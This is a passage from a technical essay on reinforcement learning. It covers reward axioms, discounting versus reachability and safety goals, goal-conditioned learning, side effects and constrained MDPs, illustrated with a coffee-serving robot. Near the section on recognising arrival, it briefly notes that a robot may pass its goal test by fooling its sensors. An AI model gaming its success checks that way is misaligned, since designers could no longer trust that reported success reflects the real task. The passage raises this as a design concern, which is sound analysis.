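Pitis starts from preferences over pairs of a state and a policy to follow from it. He adds three axioms to the four classical ones: policies that behave identically are equally good, Alice's ranking of plans does not change once the robot has taken an action, and the distant future eventually stops mattering. From these he derives a reward and a positive discount for each state and action. The discount may exceed 1 at some steps. For example, suppose each step along the high path earns 25 with a discount of 1.2, but half the time the walker slips to the middle path and continues with a plan worth 80. The utility U of walking the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U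 is 182.5.

He also proves that, for any fixed discount below 1, there is a reward whose optimal policies and optimal values agree with Alice's utilities. The values in the right-hand column of the cliff example come from this reward. It leads the walker to the low path but misranks the two plans that never reach that path. Alice must already know the optimal utilities and the transition probabilities to write this reward down, so the result doesn't provide an optimality-preserving translation.

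*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) replaced Pitis's extra axioms with one axiom, memorylessness, and worked with finite histories instead of policies. Memorylessness requires which of two futures is preferred to depend only on the current state, not on the past that led to it. The paper also showed that stronger conditions give simpler utilities. Additivity requires the strength of the preference to be unaffected by the past as well. Path-obliviousness makes only the first and last states matter, as for a chess player who cares only about the result.

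| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of transition t followed by history h |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference with one γ for all transitions | r(t) + γu(h) |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state), for some function φ |

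The third row comes from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), which also relaxes memorylessness to allow for events that end the task. A designer whose algorithm needs a fixed discount therefore has to accept a stronger axiom or change the environment. If every γ(t) is at most some constant below 1, the designer can change the environment by adding a dead-end state, the same method that removed the lift's special discount.

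### Complete preferences over finite histories

The theorem settles the reward hypothesis only if one accepts its account of goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences over policies to their meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning until someone decides how rewards add up and how the totals relate to preferences. Abel helped prove the theorem, but he and Ho describe one of its assumptions as "just one choice".

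That assumption connects finite histories to policies that run forever. Alice prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, she prefers the histories it has produced so far. Suppose each cup earns a reward of 1, without discounting. A robot that delivers a cup every eight steps from step 4 stays 499 or 500 cups ahead of one that starts the same schedule at step 4,000, so Alice prefers it, although both have a limit-average reward of 1/8. Bowling and colleagues prove that under this rule Alice always prefers a policy with a higher average, but as the example shows, she can also prefer one policy to another when their averages are equal.

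It can also leave policies unranked. If one robot delivers at steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and another at steps 2, 3, 6, 7 and so on, the lead alternates between them forever. Neither robot is eventually better, even though Alice can compare any two finite histories.

A more basic objection to completeness is that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure, an idea that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this from indifference. Suppose Alice cannot choose between a robot that films the corridors to prevent theft and one that respects her colleagues' privacy. If she were indifferent, a free biscuit with one of the robots would settle her choice. If she still cannot choose, no pair of utilities describes her attitude, because the biscuit would make two equal utilities unequal.

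A reward then has to include an exchange rate that Alice never chose. This is harmless if the robot never faces the choice, or if she would accept any exchange rate. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that an incomplete description of a goal can usually be completed in more than one way, so a suitable reward may capture more than she meant.

Bowling and colleagues apply completeness to every finite sequence of transitions, including histories the environment makes impossible. Pitis objects to this kind of requirement with the example of a chess player asked to evaluate the same pawn move made three times in a row. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid the problem by ranking only histories that can occur.

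### Independence and continuity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that someone has tossed the coin but not yet revealed it. If it landed heads, Alice gets C whatever she chooses. If it landed tails, she gets whichever of A or B she chose, and she prefers A. So she has no reason to choose B before she sees the coin.

Fairness is a harder case. Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, want the last cup. Alice is indifferent about who gets it, but she prefers a coin flip to simply handing it to either of them. This violates independence. If giving the cup to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, then a coin flip between them must be as good as one that gives Ben the cup either way, which is the same as just giving it to him. Alice's preferences can satisfy the axiom if she counts "Ana gets the cup after a coin flip" and "Ana gets the cup without one" as different outcomes, but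 the histories must then record how the robot made its decision.

People also violate independence when they pay extra for certainty, as in the Allais paradox that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* mentions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives violate it too, because they serve to keep quantities above a minimum. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by separating how people behave from what their goals are. This answers the objection that people make mistakes, but it doesn't address Alice's case if she still wants the draw after hearing the argument about the coin.

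Bowling and colleagues offer a weaker principle, sequential consistency, for people who reject independence. Under it, Alice must rank what the robot could do after a given history the same way whether that history was certain or only one of several possibilities. They find this principle much harder to reject, although constrained tasks can violate it too.

Some principle like independence is useful for planning. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that an agent with complete and transitive preferences can still have no optimal policy. Adding a consistency condition, which Shakerinava and colleagues describe as slightly weaker than independence, guarantees a deterministic optimal policy. An agent therefore doesn't need full independence to plan, and independence is more convincing as a modelling choice that makes numerical rewards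 possible than as a requirement of rationality.

Continuity is easier to give up. Suppose Alice prefers coffee to no coffee, but would refuse any chance of injuring someone, however small, to get it. She prefers no coffee to a gamble between coffee and an injury whenever the chance of injury is above 0, and prefers the gamble when that chance is 0, so no probability makes her indifferent. Shakerinava and colleagues show that such preferences correspond to a reward with two components. The robot first compares policies by their probability of safety and uses the second component only to break ties. If the discounts are below 1, a finite environment still has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state.

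This structure does not allow trade-offs. If walking to the machine carries even a one-in-a-billion risk of injury and standing still carries none, the robot will never fetch coffee. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that cases without trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

### How much the designer may observe

Bowling and colleagues also let Alice state her preferences over what she observes, which may be more than the robot observes. The theorem still applies with her observations in place of the robot's. If they include which button the robot pressed in the first room, the two-room task satisfies the fifth axiom, because the second press is then a different transition after coffee than after tea.

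In the limiting case, where the observations contain the whole past, r(t; h) counts as Markov and the fifth axiom rules nothing out, so the hypothesis has almost no content.

It is more informative to ask how much memory a task needs. Pitis constructs this memory by treating two histories as the same if they end in the same state and Alice ranks all future policies identically after both. If Alice wants equal numbers of coffees and teas at the end of the day, the robot needs to remember only the difference between the two totals. After 100 presses, that difference has 101 possible values, while there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible histories. If the number of presses is unlimited, no finite memory is enough.

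Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, proves a related result for tasks with a fixed end. He merges histories that end in the same state if Alice is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows, and remains so after any shared next step. Under his axioms, the merged histories form the smallest memory that lets her evaluate plans one step at a time.

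A reward that is Markov for Alice may not be Markov for the robot. In this version of the theorem, Alice discounts each reward before sending it. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a cup worth 1 on the first move earns 0.729 on the fourth, so a robot that sees only its own square gets different rewards for the same move. The theorem guarantees that the rewards rank policies as Alice does, but the robot may not observe enough to follow the best policy.

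## Goal states

The goal "the robot is in the office with a full cup" picks out a set of states, but it does not yet give Alice a way to score policies. Let T be the number of the move on which the robot first enters a goal state, with T = ∞ if it never does. Alice could mean any of five things:

- Reaching the goal: T is finite. This is a test for a single run. If nothing in the office is random, every plan that passes is as good as every other.
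- Reaching it with the highest probability: the robot should maximise P(T < ∞). Alur and colleagues call this a reachability task.
- Reaching it soon: the robot should keep T small, for example by minimising its expected value.
- Staying in it: the robot should spend as many steps as possible in goal states.
- Avoiding a state for ever: the robot should maximise the probability of never entering a bad state, such as one with a broken vase. This is a safety task. It is reachability turned round, because the probability of never breaking the vase is 1 minus the probability of ever breaking it.

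These tasks can favour different policies. Suppose the robot already has the coffee and can get to the office in three ways. Dashing through a side door gets it there on move 1 with probability 0.9, but otherwise locks it out permanently. Taking the corridor always gets it there on move 20. With either of these methods, it arrives too fast to stop and rolls straight out. A careful approach gets it there on move 30 with probability 0.95, and then it stays.

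| Route | Probability of arrival | Move of arrival | Expected steps in the office, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Corridor | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Careful approach | 0.95 | 30 | 922 |

Trained robots can show the same gap. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to reach a target as fast as possible. With a large enough network, the humanoid reached the target in every run but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at full speed and fell over on arrival.

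### Rewarding the first arrival

Reachability has an exact reward if Alice does not discount. The robot gets 1 the first time it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. A run that arrives has a total of 1 and any other run has a total of 0, so the expected total is

1 × P(T < ∞) + 0 × P(T = ∞) = P(T < ∞).

This reward ranks all policies correctly, including random ones, whatever the transition probabilities. A reward of −1 the first time the vase breaks does the same for safety.

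Rewarding only the first arrival requires memory. If the robot earned 1 every time it entered the office, a dash followed by one step out and one step back in would have an expected total of 1.8, compared with 1 for the corridor's certain single arrival. Alice can add a bit to the state to record whether the robot has arrived, or end the run on arrival.

With the same bit, she can use the limit average instead. Alur and colleagues give a reward of 0 at each step before the first arrival and 1 from then on. The long-run average is 1 for a run that arrives, however late, and 0 for a run that never does, so its expected value is again the probability of arrival. Swapping the two rewards gives the safety version. Both are optimality-preserving translations.

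The drawback of leaving out the discount is that delay doesn't reduce the total reward. Suppose the robot is outside the office and can enter or wait. Its total is 1 whether it enters now or waits one step and then enters. An algorithm that compares actions by the best total still available after each one finds a tie at every step, and a robot that always breaks the tie by waiting never goes in.

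*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem. Its algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal from each state, and tightens them as it learns. If the robot can circle between two states forever, the upper bound for each can stay at 1 because the upper bound for the other is 1, even if neither leads to the goal. The algorithm therefore merges such a loop into a single state. Discounting is a simpler way to break the tie, because with γ = 0.99, entering the goal now is worth 1 and entering it one step later is worth 0.99.

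### What discounting changes

With discounting, a run that first reaches the goal on move T earns γ to the power T − 1. The expected return therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal before a random deadline. With γ = 0.99, this is equivalent to giving the run a 1% chance of ending after each move.

The dash is still worth 0.9. The corridor is now worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.826, so the robot prefers a route that fails one time in ten to one that never fails. With γ = 0.999, the corridor is worth about 0.981, so the robot prefers it. The two routes are worth the same when γ¹⁹ = 0.9, at γ ≈ 0.9945.

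Alice can't settle the matter by choosing a γ above 0.9945, because a longer corridor would need a higher one.

| Discount factor γ | Longest certain route that beats the dash |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11 moves |
| 0.999 | 106 moves |
| 0.9999 | 1,054 moves |

A common alternative is a reward of −1 for each step until the robot arrives. Without discounting, the expected total measures the average delay, but any policy with some chance of never arriving scores −∞, so a policy that fails one time in a million scores the same as one that always fails. With discounting, a run that arrives on move T earns −(1 − γ^(T−1))/(1 − γ). This is the discounted reward for arrival, γ^(T−1), multiplied by a positive constant, minus a constant, so the two rewards rank policies the same way. At γ = 0.99, the dash scores −10 and the corridor about −17.4.

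If Alice knows the office, she can choose a γ that works. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) includes a proof that the best discounted score tends to the highest probability of arrival as γ tends to 1. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) has a similar result for safety in environments that the agent can only partly observe. A finite office has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a positive gap between the highest probability of arrival and the next highest. Once γ is close enough to 1, discounting cannot outweigh that gap. How close γ must be depends on the transition probabilities.

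### No discounted reward works for every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that Alice cannot avoid this dependence by designing a cleverer reward. For some sets of states, actions and labels, every discounted reward fails under some transition probabilities, meaning that a policy can be optimal for the reward but not for reaching the goal. The theorem holds for every discount factor below 1. It also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, and reward machines, which are finite-state machines that read events and issue rewards depending on their own state.

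The proof needs only four states. From the start, the robot can take a shortcut, which leads to the office with probability p and otherwise leaves it stuck in a stairwell forever. It can instead go to a lobby, where a door to the office opens with probability q at each step. Alice must choose γ and the rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, before she knows p and q.

1. She has to allow for an office where p = 1 and q = 0. There the shortcut always leads to the goal and the lobby never does, so the return from the shortcut must be higher by some margin ε.
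2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all the remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now let q be slightly above 0, but so small that the door almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps. During those steps the robot's history, and therefore its reward, is the same as if the door never opened. The expected return from the lobby can rise by only a little more than ε/2.
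4. Let p be slightly below 1, so that the expected return from the shortcut falls by at most ε/4. The shortcut still has the higher return.
5. But the door eventually opens with probability 1, so the robot always gets to the office through the lobby, whereas the shortcut sometimes fails.

The loss can be large. With a reward of 1 for arrival, γ = 0.99 and a door that opens one time in 1,000, the lobby has a value of about 0.09, so the robot prefers a shortcut that works one time in ten to a route that always works. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the lobby's value to 0.91, but it falls back to 0.09 if the door opens one time in 100,000.

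The same argument works for safety. Suppose the robot gets −1 when the vase first breaks, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot can either walk past the vase once, with a 1% chance of breaking it, after which the vase is safe forever, or stay beside it, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of breaking it at each step. Walking past is worth −0.01 and staying about −0.005, so the robot stays, even though the vase will then eventually break with probability 1.

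The limit average avoids the problem because no finite delay affects it. Palasamudram and colleagues describe the result as ruling out any reduction from reachability to discounted reward. That is slightly too strong, because the result covers only reductions that keep the environment fixed, and Alur and colleagues' theorem about enlarged environments rules out only robust reductions.

Safety tasks themselves react abruptly to small changes. Standing beside a shelf for ever is perfectly safe if the chance of a fall is exactly 0, and certain to end badly if it is one in a billion per step. Alur and colleagues show that the safest policy in one environment can have no chance of staying safe in another, even if the probabilities differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Discounted reward does not jump in this way, and for the same reason it cannot match the task. (The jump also prevents any algorithm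 from guaranteeing a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials fixed in advance.)

How much this matters depends on what Alice wants. If she would rather have a 90% chance of coffee now than certain coffee in an hour, some discounting expresses her preference better than the probability of reaching the goal does. The theorem is a problem for a designer who cares about eventual success and included the discount only because the learning algorithm required one.

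### One policy for many goals

So far the robot has had one goal. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy that takes the goal as an input, so Alice can ask for the office today and the meeting room tomorrow. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced an early algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. The algorithm transferred knowledge from one goal to another and outperformed Q-learning, a standard method, in a moderately large artificial environment.

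*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) represents each goal g as a test that a state either passes or fails. The reward for g is −1 at each step until the state passes. This gives a family of Markov rewards, one for each goal. Including the current goal in the state, which is another case of state augmentation, reduces the family to a single Markov reward.

Such rewards are hard to learn from, because a robot that never reaches the goal gets −1 at every step whatever it does. Andrychowicz and colleagues solve this by relabelling failed runs. If the robot sets out for the office and ends up in the kitchen, the run contains little information about reaching the office but shows one way to reach the kitchen. The algorithm stores the run twice, once with the office as the goal and once with the kitchen, and recomputes the rewards. It can do this because the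 goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not where those actions lead.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" illustrates the benefit of relabelling with a string of n bits, in which each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an untrained agent will practically never find the right one. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling solved it up to 50.

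Newer methods need no reward from a designer. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) uses contrastive learning. One network takes a state, an action and several candidate future states, and learns to distinguish the candidate that came later in the same run from those that came from other runs. A second network, the policy, learns to choose actions for which the first network gives the requested goal a high score. Increasing the depth of the networks from the usual 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task.

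The mathematics still includes a reward, which Wang and colleagues define as (1 − γ) times the probability of being at the goal on the next step. The value of an action is then the discounted share of future time spent at the goal. Alice does not have to write a reward, but the objective for each goal is still a discounted Markov reward, so it favors early success.

An implicit objective can also be wrong without anyone noticing. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies contrastive learning in tasks where a fall or collision ends the run. The learner samples future states from the rest of the run and gives them the same total weight however many steps remain. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, ten more steps should have a total weight of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.1, and 500 more steps about 0.99. Scaling both up to 1 makes the short run count about ten times too much. Robots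 trained this way reached the goal and then crashed or fell.

Li and colleagues restored the missing weight using only a signal for whether the run had ended in failure. Their robots spent clearly longer at the goal than those trained by the earlier method in nine of twelve navigation and locomotion tasks, and at least about as long in the other three.

### What a bare goal leaves out

A reward given only for reaching the goal is 0 on every run that never reaches it. If the coffee machine is out of beans, the robot scores 0 whether it stands still or smashes every vase in the building. Even the corrected objective of Li and colleagues gives the same score to a robot that crashes and one that wanders about harmlessly, if neither reaches the goal. If Alice cares about the difference, she has to rank failures separately.

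**Side effects.** *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a robot that reaches its goal of filling a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy road, and a program that reaches its goal of bringing disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) defines a side effect as a change that the system's actions cause but the objective does not specify.

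Weld and Etzioni add two kinds of condition to the goal. "Don't disturb" means that if something is true at the start, no action may make it false. "Restore" means that if something is true at the start, it should be true again at the end. A "don't disturb" condition is a safety requirement that takes priority over the goal, while a "restore" condition is an addition to the goal that gives way if it conflicts with the original goal. If the rule is not to disturb files that have no backup, the program can copy a file to tape before deleting it, or refuse the job. Someone still has to think of each condition in advance, and the method assumes that the planner has complete information about the initial state and that actions have predictable effects.

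These planners accept any plan that meets the goal and the conditions, whereas a reward maximiser looks for the best one. Rewriting a goal as a discounted reward therefore adds an incentive for speed that was not part of the goal. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues trace the humanoid's lunge to this incentive. In another task, a robot arm hit a cube so hard that it flew past its target. The arm passed the success test about 90% of the time but almost never kept the cube in place.

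If a run ends when the agent reaches the target, nothing it would do afterwards affects the score. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed the goal to spending k consecutive steps at the target, which in effect adds a counter to the state. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent almost 600 of 1,000 steps there. But what happens after the k steps still doesn't affect the score, and in tests with a smaller network the humanoid was still quite likely to leave the target after completing its 32 steps.

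Rewarding every step at the goal means the task doesn't have to end there. But if Alice's robot earns 1 for each step it spends in the office with a full cup, it stops earning reward when she drinks the coffee.

**How the robot recognises arrival.** In a continuous world, a robot almost never reaches an exact position, so Andrychowicz and colleagues count an object as delivered if it is within a fixed distance of the target. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must be within a certain radius of a box, have the box with the right identification number, and carry less than a certain weight. Designers usually write separate code for each test. *Do It for HER* instead puts the tests into the formula itself, so that a general-purpose logic solver can check them. This makes the tests easier to read and reuse, but Alice still has to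 choose the radius, or decide how much coffee makes a full cup. The robot then pursues whatever passes the test, and it may be able to pass by fooling its sensors.

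## Constraints

Alice's request for as many cups as possible, with an expected number of broken decorations of at most 0.01, involves two totals. A constrained MDP, or CMDP, has one reward r to maximise and one or more costs c₁, …, cₙ, each with a limit dᵢ. The task is to find a policy π that

maximises V_r(π) while keeping V_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i,

where V_r(π) and V_cᵢ(π) are the expected discounted totals of the reward and of each cost. (Some papers use long-run averages instead.) An ordinary MDP is a CMDP with no costs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a post by the reinforcement-learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári, argues that people usually find it easiest to state a problem with several objectives. A robot may have to run cheaply and smoothly, for example, while still succeeding at its task often enough.

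All these totals are linear in the occupancy measure. Each limit therefore makes a flat cut through the polytope of occupancy measures, and the best remaining point may lie on the cut, between the original corners, which correspond to deterministic policies. A linear program can find this point if Alice knows the transition probabilities. Some stationary policy is still optimal, but it may have to randomise. Szepesvári's post cites a result that with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states.

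### One visitor and half a coffee pod

In the smallest example, a robot makes one decision when a visitor arrives. It can serve coffee (action a), which has a reward of 1 and a cost of one coffee pod, or decline (action b), which has a reward and cost of 0. The expected cost may not exceed 0.5. If the robot serves with probability x, its expected reward and expected cost are both x, so the best it can do is serve with probability 0.5.

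The obvious way to turn this into a single reward is to subtract a penalty λ for each pod, so the reward is r − λc. The expected total is x(1 − λ).

| Price λ | Expected total | Optimal policies | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1x | Always serve | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | All | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.1x | Never serve | 0 |

The robot breaks the limit if the penalty is below 1 and serves no coffee if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy is optimal, including the right one and the one that always serves. Every Markov reward has an optimal deterministic policy, and both deterministic policies here are wrong, so no Markov reward makes only the right policy optimal.

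Some limits can be replaced exactly by a fixed penalty per pod. Suppose the robot can also serve a small cup, which earns a reward of 0.8 and uses half a pod. It should then always serve small cups, and a penalty of 1 per pod makes this the only optimal policy, because a small cup earns 0.3 after the penalty and the other two actions earn 0. But if Alice lowers the limit to 0.4, the robot should serve a small cup 80% of the time and otherwise decline. The matching penalty is 1.6 per pod, and serving a small cup and declining then tie again at 0. A penalty works if the limit is loose enough not to matter or equals the amount that a suitable deterministic policy uses. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, add that a fixed weighting comes close when the limit is near the highest or lowest value that the constrained quantity can take.

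### Why the right multiplier does not give the right policy

The standard way to find the price is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It combines the reward and the limit in one expression, with λ ≥ 0 as the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the lowest value of L the opponent can reach is V_r(π), by setting λ to 0. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained task.

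The Lagrangian method reverses the order. It finds the best policy for each λ, then chooses the λ that makes the resulting L smallest. In the one-visitor example, the largest value of x − λ(x − 0.5) is 1 − λ/2 for λ up to 1, and λ/2 for λ above 1. The smallest of these values is 0.5, at λ = 1, which equals the expected reward of the best policy within the limit. The two orders give the same value in any CMDP where some policy stays strictly within every limit.

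Although the method gives the right multiplier and the right value, an ordinary algorithm that maximises the reward r − λc with λ = 1 is not guaranteed to find a constrained solution. Szepesvári's post calls the assumption that it will the "scalarization fallacy". *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that the constrained solutions are always among the policies that maximise L at the right multiplier. But other policies can maximise it too, and in this example they all do. The policy x = 0.5 differs from the rest because the opponent gains nothing by changing λ afterwards. Against x = 1 the opponent would raise λ, and against x = 0 it would lower λ to 0. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent then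 adapts.

The problem is not confined to single decisions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a robot that patrols two regions connected by a hub. From the hub it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in the hub. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, with a third of the time in each place. A reward of 1 in the hub, λ₁ in the first region and λ₂ in the second gives:

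- If both multipliers are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the hub, which leaves too little for the two regions.
- If the larger multiplier is above 1, the robot does best by staying in that region forever.
- If both equal 1, every step earns the same and all policies tie.

A deterministic stationary policy always leaves the hub in the same direction, so it never visits one of the regions. Every Markov reward therefore makes some unacceptable policy optimal here too.

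The multiplier also depends on the transition probabilities. If visitors bring their own pod one time in five, serving uses 0.8 pods on average. The robot should now serve with probability 0.625, and the multiplier that produces the tie is 1.25 instead of 1.

### A reward that keeps changing

Zahavy and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the reward change. They study convex MDPs, in which the robot minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its occupancy measure. Constrained MDPs are one case, and spreading time evenly over the rooms is another. They turn the task into a game between a cost player and a policy player. In each round, the cost player sets a reward based on what the policy player has done so far, and the policy player then solves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with that reward. If both use suitable algorithms, the average occupancy measure over K rounds approaches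 the solution, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K.

In the one-visitor example, the cost player can start with λ = 0, then raise λ by 0.3 after each round in which the robot uses a pod and lower λ by 0.3 after each round in which the robot does not.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Action | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve | Decline | Serve | Decline |

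From round 4 onwards the robot alternates. It has served 52 times after 100 rounds and 502 times after 1,000, so its average cost approaches 0.5. But each round's policy is either "always serve" or "never serve", and both are wrong, so Alice has to average over all the rounds, for example by picking one of the stored policies at random. This is awkward for neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

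Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid the averaging by adding the multipliers to the state. They train one policy that takes λ as an input and maximises the weighted reward for each fixed λ. While the robot works, it keeps updating λ as in the table. λ then records how far the robot is behind on each requirement, and the policy switches when the shortfall grows large. They prove that the robot meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that depends on the size of the updates and is at most 0.075 for those in the table. In a test with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 runs met the requirements. The guarantee covers the robot's behaviour while λ keeps changing, and if Alice freezes λ at any point, she is back to a fixed reward.

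The switching can also cause problems during training. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Averaged over several training runs, progress looked smooth, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. Training could end with either behavior. To fix this, they update both players using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which predicts where the other player is heading. The final policy then converges to the solution, not just the average. Changing only one player's updates does not guarantee this.

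In his post, Szepesvári proposes letting the multiplier adapt much faster than the policy. In a simulation of a mirror image of the one-visitor problem, the policy slowly settled near 0.5 under this rule. When the policy adapted much faster than the multiplier, which he describes as the usual choice in papers on constrained learning, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small bonus for randomness and a small term in λ², so that the game has only one solution. With a weight of 0.01 on both terms, the robot in the one-visitor example serves with probability 0.51. This is slightly over the limit, so Alice would set it at 0.49 to get 0.5. The bonus breaks the tie in favour of randomising, but it is not a Markov reward, because it depends on the robot's own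 policy and not just on the latest transition.

Szepesvári concludes that constrained MDPs are different from ordinary ones, but that methods for ordinary MDPs are still useful inside a loop that adjusts the weights. Zahavy and colleagues' title, *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, is true in the sense that the sequence of rewards from such a loop is enough to train the robot, although no single reward in the sequence expresses the task.

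### How an expected limit breaks the axioms

Constraints conflict with two of the axioms behind Markov rewards, independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an example that has two moves, each either L or R. We can read L as grinding coffee beans and R as keeping still, where grinding on the second move produces a cup. The example uses two rewards. The first counts cups, and the second is 1 for a run with no grinding and −1 for any other run.

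| History | First reward (cups) | Second reward (silence) |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Alice wants as many cups as possible, provided that the expected second reward is not negative, which means at least half of the runs must be silent. She prefers any lottery that meets this limit to any that does not.

Let A be an equal chance of RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain. A yields 0.5 cups and meets the limit exactly, while B yields 1 cup but breaks the limit, so she prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss replaces either lottery with RR half the time.

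| Lottery | Expected cups | Expected silence | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one that contains B yields more cups, so her preference reverses. This violates independence, because the same RR was mixed into both.

For continuity, let D be an equal chance of LR and RR, which meets the limit but yields no cups. Alice prefers A to D, and D to LL. The axiom requires some gamble between A and LL to be exactly as good as D. But any chance of LL, however small, makes the expected silence negative and the gamble worse than D, while A on its own is better than D. No probability in between makes her indifferent. (Bowling and colleagues' printed version uses RR as the worst option, but RR meets the limit according to their own table, so the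 example needs LL in its place.)

The trouble arises because no single run obeys or breaks an expected limit, so whether a noisy run is acceptable depends on how often the other possible runs would have been silent. Suppose the one-visitor limit of 0.5 pods is an average over all days, including those when the office is closed and the robot uses none. If the office is always open, the robot serves a visitor half the time. If the office had only an 80% chance of opening, the robot serves with probability 0.625 when it does open, and if the chance was 50%, the robot always serves. The robot faces the same visitor in all three cases, but behaves differently because the office had a different chance of being closed. Szepesvári's post and Ding and colleagues both give examples in which the best policy depends in this way on where the agent might have started, which does not happen in an ordinary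 MDP.

### Limits that every run must obey

A limit that applies to each run separately is easier to handle. One kind is a ban, such as "never break the vase". If Alice knows which transitions are possible, she can enforce it as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the vase is broken as unsafe.
2. Remove every action that has any chance of leading to an unsafe state.
3. If a state has no actions left, mark it as unsafe too.
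4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If the starting state is still safe at the end, what remains is an ordinary MDP in which the robot cannot break the vase, so Alice can keep her original reward. If the starting state is unsafe, every policy has some risk of breaking the vase. Alice then has to decide how much risk to accept, and a limit on the probability of a breakage is again an expected limit.

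As Szepesvári's post points out, a ban is a limit on expected cost with the threshold set to zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in practically every run. In this extreme case, the robot gains nothing from randomising.

Removing an action differs from penalizing it heavily. If delivering a cup is worth 1 and the penalty for breaking a vase is 1,000, the robot will accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking the vase when it can't deliver the cup otherwise. For any finite penalty, there is some risk small enough for the robot to take. But a learner that can only sample transitions cannot be sure which actions to remove, since 10,000 safe trips past the vase are compatible with a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the rule bans an action itself, such as opening the storeroom door, Alice can remove that action without knowing any probabilities. Engineers often put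 such rules in a safety filter, a separate component that changes forbidden actions before they take effect. The learner then treats the filter as part of its environment, but someone still has to design the filter.

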